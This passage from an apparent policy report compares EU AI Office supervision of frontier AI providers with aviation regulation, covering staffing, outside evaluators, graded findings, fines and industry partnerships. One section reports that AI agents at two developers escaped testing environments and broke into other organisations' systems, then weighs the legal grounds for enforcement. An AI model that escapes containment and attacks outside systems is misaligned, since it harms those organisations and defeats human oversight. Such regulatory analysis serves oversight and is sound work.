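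Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the November open letter, recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. According to Christoph, the group judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for its coming enforcement work. Christoph adds that the Office's new duties under the Digital Omnibus make the shortage worse.

Dividing each staffing figure by the 5 to 15 providers that the drafters expected gives:

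| Staff | People per provider, if there are 5 | People per provider, if there are 15 |
|---|---|---|
| About 40 (the safety unit in September 2026) | 8 | 2.7 |
| 100 (the drafters' target for the safety unit) | 20 | 6.7 |
| 160 (Pour Demain's target for supervising general-purpose models) | 32 | 10.7 |

These ratios make the Office look better staffed than it is because they include managers and assistants and don't account for the staff's other work, such as writing guidance and working with other governments.

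The FAA assigns several dozen inspectors to one large airline, about as many people as the safety unit has for all frontier developers combined. But an airline has hundreds of aircraft spread over many airports, while a developer has a few models and offices, so it should need fewer inspectors. Bank supervision is probably a better guide, because bank supervisors also spend most of their time on how a company manages its risks. The Federal Reserve has 15 to 20 people for each of the largest banks. At that ratio, 40 staff would cover two or three developers.

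A better way to set a staffing target is to add up the work, as aviation authorities are supposed to do. Suppose 15 providers each send four Model Reports or major updates a year, and studying one properly takes six person-weeks. The Office also follows three commitments at each provider through the four-step scale, at eight person-weeks each, and runs ten evaluations of its own, at 40 person-weeks each. The total is 1,120 person-weeks, or about 25 people working 44 weeks a year.

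On these assumptions, a staff of 40 could do the routine work with about 15 people left for incidents, formal investigations, guidance and management. If the reports and commitments took twice as long as expected, the routine work alone would need about 42 people. These rough estimates suggest that the present unit can manage only if little goes wrong, and that the drafters' figure of 100 is not excessive. The Office could improve the estimates by recording and publishing how long its first reviews take.

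### The Scientific Panel and the Lead Scientific Adviser

The Office can also draw on outside experts. On 1 June 2026, the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts serving two-year terms. Their experience includes frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing. They advise on systemic risks, evaluation methods and which models belong in the top class. In November, Uuk named Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

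The Lead Scientific Adviser is Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford known for work on the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems. The European Commission expects Abate to support model testing and evaluation, among other scientific work.

The scientific panel gives the Office access to specialists it could never employ full-time, and can alert the Office to systemic risks without being asked. But the panel can't replace permanent staff, because it also advises national authorities, and a member who spends a few days on a Model Report won't know what the provider said about the same test a year earlier.

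### Delegated certification and the 737 MAX

Aviation authorities have relied on outside expertise on a much larger scale. No authority can employ enough specialists to check every part of an airliner, so the FAA lets some manufacturers' employees do certification work on its behalf. At Boeing, an internal unit examines designs and signs findings that they meet the rules. Boeing pays the unit's members, but they represent the FAA when they do this work. The FAA chooses which findings to delegate and makes the others itself. At the time of the 737 MAX, the unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw it had a few dozen staff.

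Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading. Boeing originally designed MCAS to make small corrections in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. During flight testing, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far. Key FAA officials did not know about the change, and the agency agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

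In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to assess independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate. The team also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who did the work the FAA had delegated. The House transportation committee's September 2020 report cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure.

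In December 2020, Congress changed the law to require the FAA to approve the people a manufacturer chooses for its unit. The FAA also can't delegate certain safety-critical findings until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

Delegating to Boeing was reasonable, and the FAA still does it, because Boeing's engineers usually know more about a Boeing design than anyone at the FAA. But to decide well what to delegate, the FAA had to understand the design well enough to recognise the dangerous parts. It did not understand MCAS that well, so it did not realise that it should have examined the software more closely itself.

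### Experts chosen by the Commission and evaluators chosen by providers

The AI Office has no equivalent of Boeing's unit, because nobody at an AI developer can sign a finding on the Office's behalf. The Office can get outside help with testing in two ways, which differ mainly in who chooses the expert.

Under the Code, a signatory chooses its own external evaluators and agrees the terms with them. It can go without external evaluators if it has searched early and found nobody suitable. The evaluators it chooses have much the same reason to be lenient as private verifiers that developers hire.

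The Commission can also appoint experts to evaluate a model on its behalf under Article 92 of the AI Act. Article 3 of the Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 sets out how it must assess their independence. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, whether the expert has had a contract with the provider concerned or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier evaluations the expert did for it. Experts declare their interests and must stay independent throughout their appointment.

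A provider may object to an expert, but the objection can end the appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria, and even then the Commission decides whether to end it. This should make it hard for a provider to delay an evaluation by objecting to the Commission's choice of expert.

Article 4 gives the Commission three ways to find experts. It can publish a call with selection criteria and keep a standing list of suitable people, appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly, or use a procurement procedure. A standing list would save time after an incident because the Commission could choose from it without a new competition.

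The independence test may create a shortage of evaluators. Christoph points out that even fewer evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models than work in the Office. Many of the best gained their experience by working with developers, as METR has with Anthropic and Apollo Research with OpenAI. Article 3 does not automatically exclude them, because the Commission only has to take such contracts into account. But the Commission might have to choose between an evaluator with recent ties to the industry and one with less experience. It could ease the problem by paying a few organisations a retainer to keep their staff available and accept no work from providers.

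Outside evaluators also need access to the models. The Next Web reported that the Office and its evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, in the months before the Commission could order providers to grant it.

### Which work can be contracted out

Suppose the Office hires a security company to try 200 ways of getting around a model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, and six work. The company can probably design the attacks, run them and count the successes better than officials could. The Office could also pay outsiders to build new tests, repeat a provider's evaluations or examine a data centre's security.

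Officials still have to decide whether six successes out of 200 are too many. That depends on what the model can do, how quickly the provider would notice an attacker, and how much risk the public should bear, which is both a political and a technical judgement. Officials also have to choose what to test. If nobody at the Office understands that a new training method makes a model's reasoning harder to read, nobody will ask a contractor to look for the consequences. The FAA made a similar mistake with MCAS.

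The Office needs enough technical staff of its own to question a contractor's results and recognise when a contractor has tested the wrong thing. Its staff must also judge whether a Framework's thresholds are suitable and whether a provider has corrected a problem. Contractors can advise on these decisions, but their contracts end, and the Commission has to defend the decisions in court. Contracting out most of the testing would let a smaller staff cover more models, but those staff would have to be very good.

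### Whether supervision fees would help

The fees and charges that companies pay for certification and similar services supply well over half of EASA's income, and most of the rest comes from the EU budget. When manufacturers submit more designs for certification, EASA also receives more money for the staff who examine them. The AI Office's income does not rise with its workload in this way, because the AI Act does not require model providers to pay for their supervision.

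The cost would be small for the largest developers. If each official cost €150,000 a year, including office space and support, 100 officials would cost €15 million a year. Split equally, that would be €1 million each for 15 providers, or €3 million each for five. Testing would add to the cost, since running a frontier model through thousands of long tasks is expensive.

The EU already charges large online platforms a supervision fee under the Digital Services Act, its law on online content. The fee can't exceed 0.05% of a platform's worldwide annual net income, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. This would be a poor model for AI, because a frontier developer can lose billions. A fee based on turnover or on the number of models with systemic risk would work better. A charge for each Model Report might tempt companies to file fewer. The EU would also have to set out the method of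 calculation in the right kind of legal act. In September 2025, its General Court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had used the wrong kind.

A regulator paid by the companies it supervises might go easy on them. The risk is lower if the fee is compulsory and the companies can't switch to another regulator. A developer that wants to sell in the EU can't switch, and neither can a manufacturer that pays fees to EASA, because only EASA issues EU design certificates.

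Fees would help less with recruitment. They would make the 40 posts planned for 2027 less dependent on budget negotiations and could pay for outside experts and computing power. But a Canadian engineer leaving Google DeepMind would still be ineligible for a staff post, and a French engineer would still face the Commission's pay scales and a one-year contract. Changing these hiring rules for a few dozen technical specialists may be politically harder than raising the money.

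## Findings, corrective action and penalties

When inspectors find that a company has broken a rule, the authority has to decide how serious the breach is, how long the company has to correct it, and what happens if it does not. Aviation rules cover all three decisions, for breaches ranging from minor lapses to fraud. The AI Act gives the Commission severe powers over model providers, including heavy fines and withdrawal of a model from the market, but it sets out very little procedure for ordinary shortcomings.

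### Level 1 and level 2 findings

ARO.GEN.350, part of the EU's air operations regulation, divides findings into two levels. The UK version, the CAA's *ARO.GEN.350 Findings and corrective actions*, defines a level 1 finding as a significant breach that lowers safety or seriously endangers flight safety. A level 2 finding is a breach that could do so.

An aviation authority can record a finding when an airline breaches the law, the terms of its certificate, or its own procedures and manuals.

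Some breaches are always level 1. They include denying inspectors access, falsifying documents to get or keep a certificate, using the certificate fraudulently, and having no accountable manager.

After a level 1 finding, the authority must act immediately to prohibit or limit the airline's activities. It may also suspend or revoke the certificate. After a level 2 finding, the airline initially has up to three months to correct the problem. This period starts when the authority notifies the airline in writing, according to the CAA's *GM2 ARO.GEN.350(d) Findings and corrective actions*. The authority assesses the airline's plan for correcting the problem and may extend the period if it agrees to a satisfactory plan. It must also record every finding, the correction and the date it closed the finding.

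Suppose an inspector discovers that 12 of an airline's 300 cabin crew have missed their firefighting refresher training. The authority records a level 2 finding and writes to the airline on 1 March 2027, giving it until 1 June. The airline offers to retrain the 12 people and to change its rostering software so it can't assign anyone whose training has expired. The authority accepts because the plan also deals with the cause of the problem.

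If the airline has done nothing by 1 June, the authority must raise the finding to level 1 and limit the airline's activities. The training gap may be no more dangerous than it was in March, but the airline has shown that it does not correct problems when told to. This automatic escalation gives airlines a strong reason to take small findings seriously, without any fine.

### From compliance action to revocation

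The FAA has three kinds of response under Order 2150.3C, its enforcement instructions to staff: compliance action, administrative action and legal enforcement action.

Under the FAA's *Compliance Program*, which dates from 2015, inspectors use compliance actions for unintentional lapses that come from flawed procedures, simple mistakes or poor understanding, provided the company is willing and able to cooperate. A compliance action can be an on-the-spot correction, counselling or extra training, and it does not count as a finding of violation. Inspectors cannot use one for intentional, reckless or criminal conduct, or where there is any other significant safety risk. The agency reasons that the threat of punishment can stop people from sharing safety information. The danger is that inspectors will be too trusting, as they were when Southwest disclosed its missed inspections and kept flying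 the aircraft.

Administrative action is the middle step. ARSA's *FAA Enforcement Process*, from a trade association for aircraft repair companies, describes two forms. In a warning notice, the FAA sets out the facts and tells the company that it may have committed a violation. A letter of correction records what the company has done or agreed to do about the problem. If the company does not finish the agreed work, the FAA may begin legal enforcement.

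Legal enforcement means a civil penalty or action against the company's certificate. According to the FAA's *Enforcement Actions*, a suspension for a fixed number of days is a punishment and a deterrent. An indefinite suspension lasts until the holder shows that it meets the required standards. The FAA revokes a certificate when it decides the holder is no longer qualified. Holders can appeal most of these orders to the NTSB and then to a federal court.

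The maximum civil penalty for a larger company is $75,000 per violation, before annual adjustments for inflation. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil penalties*, each day or flight can count as a separate violation. The FAA can order a company to pay up to $1.2 million on its own authority, which is the maximum for 16 violations. For anything larger, the FAA has to settle with the company or refer the case to the Justice Department, which can take the company to court.

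Actual penalties can be far below the legal maximum. Southwest settled for $7.5 million over 61,242 flights on uninspected aircraft. That is less than 0.2% of the maximum at today's rate, about $4.6 billion, although the maximum was lower at the time.

When the FAA settles a large case through a compromise order, the company's enforcement record contains no formal finding of violation unless the company agrees to one. An official who later checks only formal findings for a pattern could miss the case.

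### EU fines on holders of EASA certificates

National law sets the penalties for most European airlines, but the EU can itself fine companies that hold a certificate from EASA, such as aircraft designers. Under Article 84 of the basic aviation law, in EASA's *SECTION I* (2018), the Commission may, at EASA's request, fine such a company up to 4% of its annual turnover, plus up to 2.5% of its average daily turnover for each day the breach continues. It may use these fines only when other measures would be inadequate or disproportionate.

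The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 646/2012* (2012) sets out the procedure. EASA notifies the company of the allegations and sets a period for voluntary compliance. If the company complies in time, EASA must close the case. Otherwise, EASA sends a statement of objections, hears the company's reply, and reports to the Commission within 12 months of the first notice. If EASA has found a breach, its report proposes a penalty amount. The Commission then decides, taking into account the company's good faith and cooperation and whether the breach is a repeat.

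EASA could already withdraw a certificate, which is the most severe sanction. The EU added fines for cases in which withdrawal would be excessive, and the European Commission described the fines as a more "graduated response".

### The limit on Boeing's production

The FAA's most important measure against Boeing after the door plug accident was a limit on 737 MAX production. On 24 January 2024, 19 days after the accident, the agency announced that it would not let Boeing expand production until the company satisfied it that its quality problems had been dealt with. This kept the maximum at 38 a month. The FAA first agreed to an increase, to 42 a month, in October 2025.

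At first the limit had little effect, since Boeing built fewer than 38 aircraft a month for most of 2024. It mattered much more in 2025, when Boeing reached 38 and wanted to build more. That September, the FAA also proposed $3.1 million in civil penalties for violations at Boeing, some connected with the door plug. If a 737 MAX sells for about $50 million after discounts, four extra aircraft a month are worth about $200 million a month in sales, more than 60 times the proposed penalties. The limit may only have delayed those sales, but it still gave Boeing a much larger financial reason to improve than the penalties did.

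By September 2026, Boeing was aiming for a steady 737 MAX production rate of 47 a month. Its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, blamed slow wing production for the delay in reaching that rate, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*.

The FAA also controls the certificates that each new aircraft needs before delivery. It stopped letting Boeing issue them for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, and had its own inspectors issue them instead. In September 2025, it began letting Boeing issue them in alternate weeks. It restored Boeing's authority for all new aircraft of both types in July 2026, after an eight-month safety review (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) called the decision a significant milestone for the company.

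A regulator can put a restriction in place quickly and lift it in stages as the company improves, but it can't adjust a fine this way once the company has paid it.

### What the Commission can require under Article 93

The Commission can also restrict an AI model. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows it, "where necessary and appropriate", to request that a provider:

- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover the duties of all providers and the EU representatives of foreign ones;
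- add safeguards, if an evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The word "request" is misleading, because the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

The first kind of measure does not cover Article 55, which contains the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. Suppose the AI Office reads a Framework and concludes that its threshold for dangerous hacking ability is unsuitable. The Commission would have to evaluate the model before it could require better safeguards. It could restrict the model without an evaluation, but withdrawing it over one badly chosen threshold would probably be disproportionate. In practice, the Office would have to ask for a correction and rely on the threat of a fine. This gap is strange because the Frameworks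 exist to meet the duties in Article 55.

A partial restriction might often be the best use of Article 93. For example, the Commission could let a provider keep selling a model but require it to offer the model's advanced hacking abilities only to customers whose identity it has checked. The Commission could relax the restriction once independent testers had failed to get past the checks.

The Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission requests a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to add safeguards, the Commission may make that commitment binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can resolve an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the rules. A binding commitment could produce safeguards much sooner than a contested case.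 But other developers would learn less about what the law requires, because the Commission would not have to decide whether the original safeguards were inadequate.

### The size of the fines

Under *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failed to answer a request for information, or answered it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly;
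- failed to carry out a measure requested under Article 93;
- failed to give access to a model for an evaluation.

The same ceiling, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, applies to all four.

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, 3% of which is €15 million. Below that turnover, the €15 million limit applies, so the maximum fine is a larger share of a smaller company's turnover. For a provider with a turnover of €50 million, the maximum is 30%.

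For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, or about 11 days of sales. If a fifth of its sales, worth €4 billion a year, are in the EU, losing all of them would cost it more than the maximum fine after about 55 days. A long withdrawal from the market is therefore a greater threat to a large developer than the fine, as the production limit was for Boeing.

The maximum penalties in the three regimes differ in structure:

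| Company | Maximum fine | If the breach continues |
|---|---|---|
| A larger American airline or manufacturer | $75,000 per violation, before inflation adjustments | Each day or flight can count as a new violation |
| A holder of an EASA certificate | 4% of annual turnover | Up to 2.5% of average daily turnover for each day |
| A provider of a general-purpose AI model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No daily rate set |

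Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in its list of factors for setting an amount, but it gives no rate for them and does not expressly empower the Commission to impose them. The Commission probably can't charge a model provider for each day it fails to correct a breach. It could count the delay when it sets the fine, since it must consider how long the breach lasted. It must also consider any commitments the provider has made under Article 93 or a code of practice, which may help signatories.

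### From suspicion to a fine

Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 sets out the steps from a Commission investigation to a fine. The Commission may demand information, evaluate a model and request measures before it opens formal proceedings.

The Commission may also order urgent interim measures at that stage, such as keeping a model off the market, but their legal basis may be open to challenge. The Act lets the Commission adopt detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine, but its articles on model providers do not mention interim measures, and Article 101 does not list disobeying such an order as a separate breach. A provider facing the loss of its European sales would have good reason to raise both points in court.

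After opening proceedings and gathering evidence, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider can then see the evidence and has at least 21 days to reply. Its reply can't exceed 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. The provider may ask for more time if it gives good reasons, and the Commission must consider whether the delay would harm the investigation.

If the Commission sends its preliminary findings on Wednesday 1 December 2027, the period starts the next working day and the earliest deadline is 22 December. The Commission then decides whether to impose a fine. The provider can challenge the decision before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

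If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case by a formal decision. It can reopen the case if the provider breaks a binding commitment, if the measures taken prove ineffective, if the decision rested on wrong information, or if the systemic risks from the model change significantly. Unlike the holder of an EASA certificate who complies in time, a provider that corrects its breach has no right to have the case closed.

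The European Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the breach or, if the breach was continuous or repeated, from the day it ended. Any investigative step, including a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years. The overall limit is ten years, not counting time in court. If a provider committed a breach on 1 March 2027 and the Commission first asked about it on 1 June 2028, it could impose a fine until June 2033. Further steps could extend this to March 2037 at the latest.

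The regulation sets no deadline for finishing a case. Cases under the EU's law on online content give some idea of how long one might take. Christoph notes that the Commission opened its first cases under that law within months but imposed no fines in the first year. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025. An AI developer could replace its most capable model several times during a case of that length.

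### The first test case

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of testing environments and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews as summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews also asked whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing.

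Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, did not name the two companies when discussing the Office's requests in October. Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. A few days later, in a Dublin speech quoted by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Virkkunen said the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies follow the rules.

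On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, and that these could open that month or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc, who summarised the report on 6 December, the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. Officially, it was still assessing the companies' replies.

Some of this delay was unavoidable, because the Commission had no enforcement powers until August. But by early December it had still not said publicly whether either company's testing environments were now secure. An aviation authority that found a comparable failure at an airline could have limited the relevant operations at once and lifted the limit after checking the fix.

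### The dispute over research

The main legal obstacle is Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market. Both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers argue that the Commission can't act on them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

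The outcome may depend on which models were involved. The European Commission explains in its questions and answers that placing a model on the market means making it available for the first time. The exemption seems hard to apply if the company was testing a model it already sold in the EU, because those tests came after that moment. If the model was unreleased, the company's argument is much stronger.

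The Commission could answer that Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use. The duty to address development risks would have little effect if the exemption covered all development. But the exemption limits the whole Act, including Article 55. The two provisions are consistent if the duty covers the development of models that eventually reach the market, and the provider must account for those risks by release. On that reading, a company would not breach Article 55 merely because an unreleased model escaped.

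The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act uses this term for planned trials of an AI system outside a laboratory, so it does not obviously apply to an agent that escapes onto the open internet by accident. The Commission would have a better argument if a company had deliberately connected an agent to live external systems.

The dates may cause another problem, because OpenAI disclosed its breach in July and Article 101 has applied only since 2 August. The company could argue that the Commission can't fine it for earlier conduct, even though the underlying duties already applied. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that poor containment continued after that date and affected a released model.

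The Commission might avoid some of these difficulties by bringing a narrower case. It could examine whether the companies' released models relied on the same security arrangements, or whether their Model Reports needed updating after the incidents. It could also fine a company for giving misleading answers, provided it had the right to ask the questions. If the courts took the broad view of the exemption, only a change in the law would bring tests of unreleased models under the Act.

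### What is missing between a letter and a fine

The AI Office can talk to a provider, demand information, test a model and seek binding commitments. It has no routine way to record that a provider has fallen short, grade the problem and set a deadline for correcting it. Preliminary findings come closest to an aviation finding, but the Commission sends them only when it is considering a fine.

Suppose the Office learns that a provider ran a cyber test two weeks late and did not explain a change to its Framework. Neither lapse justifies a fine of €600 million. An official might write to the provider, which apologises and promises to do better. The Act does not require anyone to check that it does, and if the lapses recur 18 months later, a new official may not know about the first letter.

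Informality has advantages. Engineers may fix a problem within a week if an official calls them, whereas a formal finding would probably go to the legal department first. The FAA created its compliance actions partly because it wanted companies to talk openly. With so few providers to supervise, the Office might also expect the mere possibility of a fine to keep them cooperative.

Aviation inspectors can use a compliance action with some confidence because they can take stronger steps if it fails. The AI Office has fewer such options. If a provider ignores an informal letter, the next step may be a long case over a breach that looks too small to justify one, and companies will notice if the Office never brings such a case.

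### A two-level scale for Frameworks

The Office could adapt the aviation levels to Frameworks as follows:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | A significant breach that has weakened the control of a systemic risk, or that conceals one | A breach that could weaken the control of a systemic risk |
| Examples | Releasing a model without safeguards its Framework requires; falsifying test results; having nobody with the authority to stop a release | Missing the yearly self-assessment; running a test late; using a threshold that ignores the margin for error |
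| The company's deadline | Contain the problem at once and report within two working days | Send a plan within ten working days and finish the correction within 60 days |
| The Office's response | Propose a restriction on the model and consider proceedings for a fine | Assess the plan and raise the finding to level 1 if the company misses the deadline |
| Closing the finding | Officials or independent testers confirm that the safeguard works | Officials see evidence that staff are using the corrected procedure |

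The sixty-day correction period is shorter than aviation's three months because signatories must generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months, and a three-month period could take up half the time between reports. The Office could allow one extension if the company had a good plan and the delay did not increase the risk.

Officials could still deal with an honest mistake informally if the company corrected it within a few days, but they should record it so that they can recognise a repeat.

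Three examples from earlier sections show how the grading might work. One company released a model three weeks before introducing the identity checks that its Framework required. This would be a level 1 finding, because the safeguard was missing while the public could use the model. Switching on the checks would end the immediate danger, but the Office would keep the finding open until the company explained why nobody had stopped the release and showed what it had changed.

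Another company's Framework compared a test score with the 50% threshold without allowing for error. This would be a level 2 finding. If the Office wrote to the company on Monday 1 February 2027, its corrective action plan would be due by 15 February and the correction by 2 April. To correct the problem, the company might use a larger test or add a rule for borderline scores.

The third company made three different mistakes in its cyber testing within a year. Each might be a level 2 finding on its own, but the last should be level 1 because the earlier corrections had evidently not made the testing reliable.

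The Office could introduce most of this as policy, without new legislation. Each finding would have to cite a duty in the Act, because a departure from the voluntary Code, or from a company's own Framework, is only evidence that the company has breached the law. The company should have a chance to comment before the Office confirms a finding. If findings had legal consequences of their own, companies could probably challenge them in court.

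A policy could not make restrictions automatic, as they are for an airline with a level 1 finding. The Commission would still have to show in each case that a restriction was necessary and appropriate. Lawmakers could help by adding the duties in Article 55 to those the Commission can enforce directly under Article 93, and by setting a daily penalty for failing to correct a breach on time.

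## Industry partnership and the drafting of rules

Regulators also need to work with companies that have done nothing wrong, because companies hold most of the safety data and will have to implement any new rule. American aviation regulators do this through a joint safety team, a pool of confidential data and committees that advise on regulations. The AI Office has worked with developers mainly by having the Code drafted with their input and, since February 2026, through a forum for signatories.

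### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people. In February 1997, a White House commission under Vice President Al Gore set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. The FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions then formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). One co-chair comes from government and the other from industry, and each member organization sends someone senior enough to commit the organization to action. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described CAST's methods in AeroSafety World (2007).

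CAST started with the deadliest kinds of accident, including those in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground. One team wrote out the sequence of events in ten well-documented crashes of this kind and identified what had gone wrong in each. It proposed 106 remedies and scored them for effectiveness. Another team narrowed these to eight projects by considering whether each remedy was technically possible, affordable, quick to introduce and acceptable to the public, and whether it would need a lengthy change in regulations.

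To choose between projects, analysts at the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) weight each past accident by its severity and estimate how much each project would have reduced the risk of that accident. CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) measures risk in "full planeload equivalents", so an accident that kills half the people on board would count as 0.5. The 65 accidents in that period total 13.9.

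Suppose three past accidents are weighted by severity at 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1, for a total of 1.6. A new cockpit warning would have cut the risk of the worst accident by 90% and of the next worst by 40%, without affecting the mildest. It would have removed 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 of the 1.6, or 69% of the weighted risk. If only half the fleet has the warning, the estimate falls to about 34%.

CAST also rejects measures that cost a lot for little extra safety. Matthews put the cost of its plan at $540 million over 13 years and the savings from avoided accidents at more than $670 million a year. If those estimates were roughly right, the airlines had a good financial reason to volunteer.

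### The claimed 83% reduction

The fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), which does not show the calculation. The figure could be an estimate from CAST's model or a comparison of actual deaths. In 2007, the model gave a 73% reduction from CAST's projects, assuming the analysts had judged their effectiveness correctly. The FAA's figure is more likely a comparison of actual deaths, because the agency also attributes the decline to new aircraft, regulations and other activities.

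Comparisons of actual deaths depend heavily on the years chosen. An award citation quoted by NATA (2017), an aviation trade association, credits CAST with the 83% reduction and mentions two consecutive years without deaths on scheduled airlines. In February 2009, just after the period ended, a Colgan Air crash near Buffalo killed all 49 people on board. The accident rate fell by less, 65% over about ten years, according to a 2007 New York Times article summarised in AVweb's *Airlines Show Dramatic Safety Improvement*.

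Flying was also becoming safer worldwide. Arnold Barnett and colleagues found that a passenger's risk of death halves about every decade, according to MIT News. If US risk would have halved over the ten years anyway, 50% of it would have remained. Only 17% remained by the FAA's figure, so CAST and other American factors would account for a further cut of about two-thirds. With the 65% figure, the further cut would be 30%. But other countries adopted some of CAST's measures, so CAST may also have contributed to the worldwide trend.

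Chance probably helped too, since the partnership began after an unusually bad run of accidents. Some of the improvement also came from compulsory measures, such as the FAA's requirement that airliners have terrain warning systems by 2005. CAST very likely made flying safer, but 83% is too high an estimate of its contribution.

### Pooled safety data

As crashes became rare, CAST needed to learn from flights that had landed safely. In 2007, the FAA started the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which combines government data with flight recordings and employee reports that airlines provide voluntarily. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the pooled data. By 2018, ASIAS members included 46 scheduled airlines, and its data came from operators responsible for 99% of US commercial airline operations.

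The data showed that terrain warning systems sometimes sounded when the aircraft was in no danger, and pilots were learning to ignore them. ASIAS analysts worked out which conditions set off the false alarms, CAST adopted two measures to reduce them, and pilots then reported fewer. A single airline with only its own data might have blamed its crews or one difficult airport.

### Separation from enforcement

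Airlines share this information because the FAA has limited its own use of it. CAST members may not pass on sensitive data unless the owner agrees. Under FAA regulations, the agency can't use data from an approved flight-recording programme to punish the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

The FAA gives an example from 2017, when an airline crew landed on a taxiway instead of the runway at an airport without a control tower. The crew reported the mistake and explained that they had seen only taxiway lights. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, and the outage could have misled the next crew too. Pilots who feared for their licences might have disclosed much less.

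This protection can leave inspectors less informed. In 2013, the US Transportation Department's Inspector General reported that the FAA did not let its own inspectors see the confidential ASIAS data, according to The Washington Times (2013). An inspector could therefore plan a visit to an airline without knowing about a problem that was obvious in the pooled data.

The FAA partly makes up for this through the SMS. An airline can decide against a CAST measure, but inspectors check whether it has considered the risks that CAST and ASIAS have identified, and may increase surveillance if it has not.

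The separation applies to data more than to people. In October 2007, Hank Krakowski, a United Airlines executive and CAST's industry co-chair, was about to become the FAA's chief operating officer (Arkansas Online, 2007). He would run air traffic control rather than oversee airlines, but regulators and industry draw on the same small group of experts.

### Committees that advise on aviation rules

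Companies also help to prepare binding rules. Since 1991, the FAA has had a standing Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee, whose meetings are generally open to the public. It can also set up temporary committees that may meet in private. One of these, with members from across the industry, recommended an SMS requirement in March 2010. The FAA proposed a rule for airlines that November and issued the final rule in 2015.

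The committees only advise, and the FAA still has to publish its proposal, invite comments from anyone and respond to the important ones in the final rule. When LifeFlight of Maine asked for a phased introduction of the 2024 SMS rule, outsiders could read the request and the agency's reasons for refusing it. EASA also publishes draft rules and responds to comments.

### How the Code was drafted

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs for the drafting of the Code, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere joined the process. One of the four working groups dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and governance, and their work became the safety and security chapter. Participants could comment in meetings or, according to the European Commission, in writing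 within two weeks.

The chairs published a first draft on 14 November 2024, a second in December and a third in March 2025. The final Code appeared on 10 July, ten weeks after the target date of 2 May. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs, starting on 23 October 2024. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) explains that this was because providers are the Code's main addressees.

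### What changed between drafts

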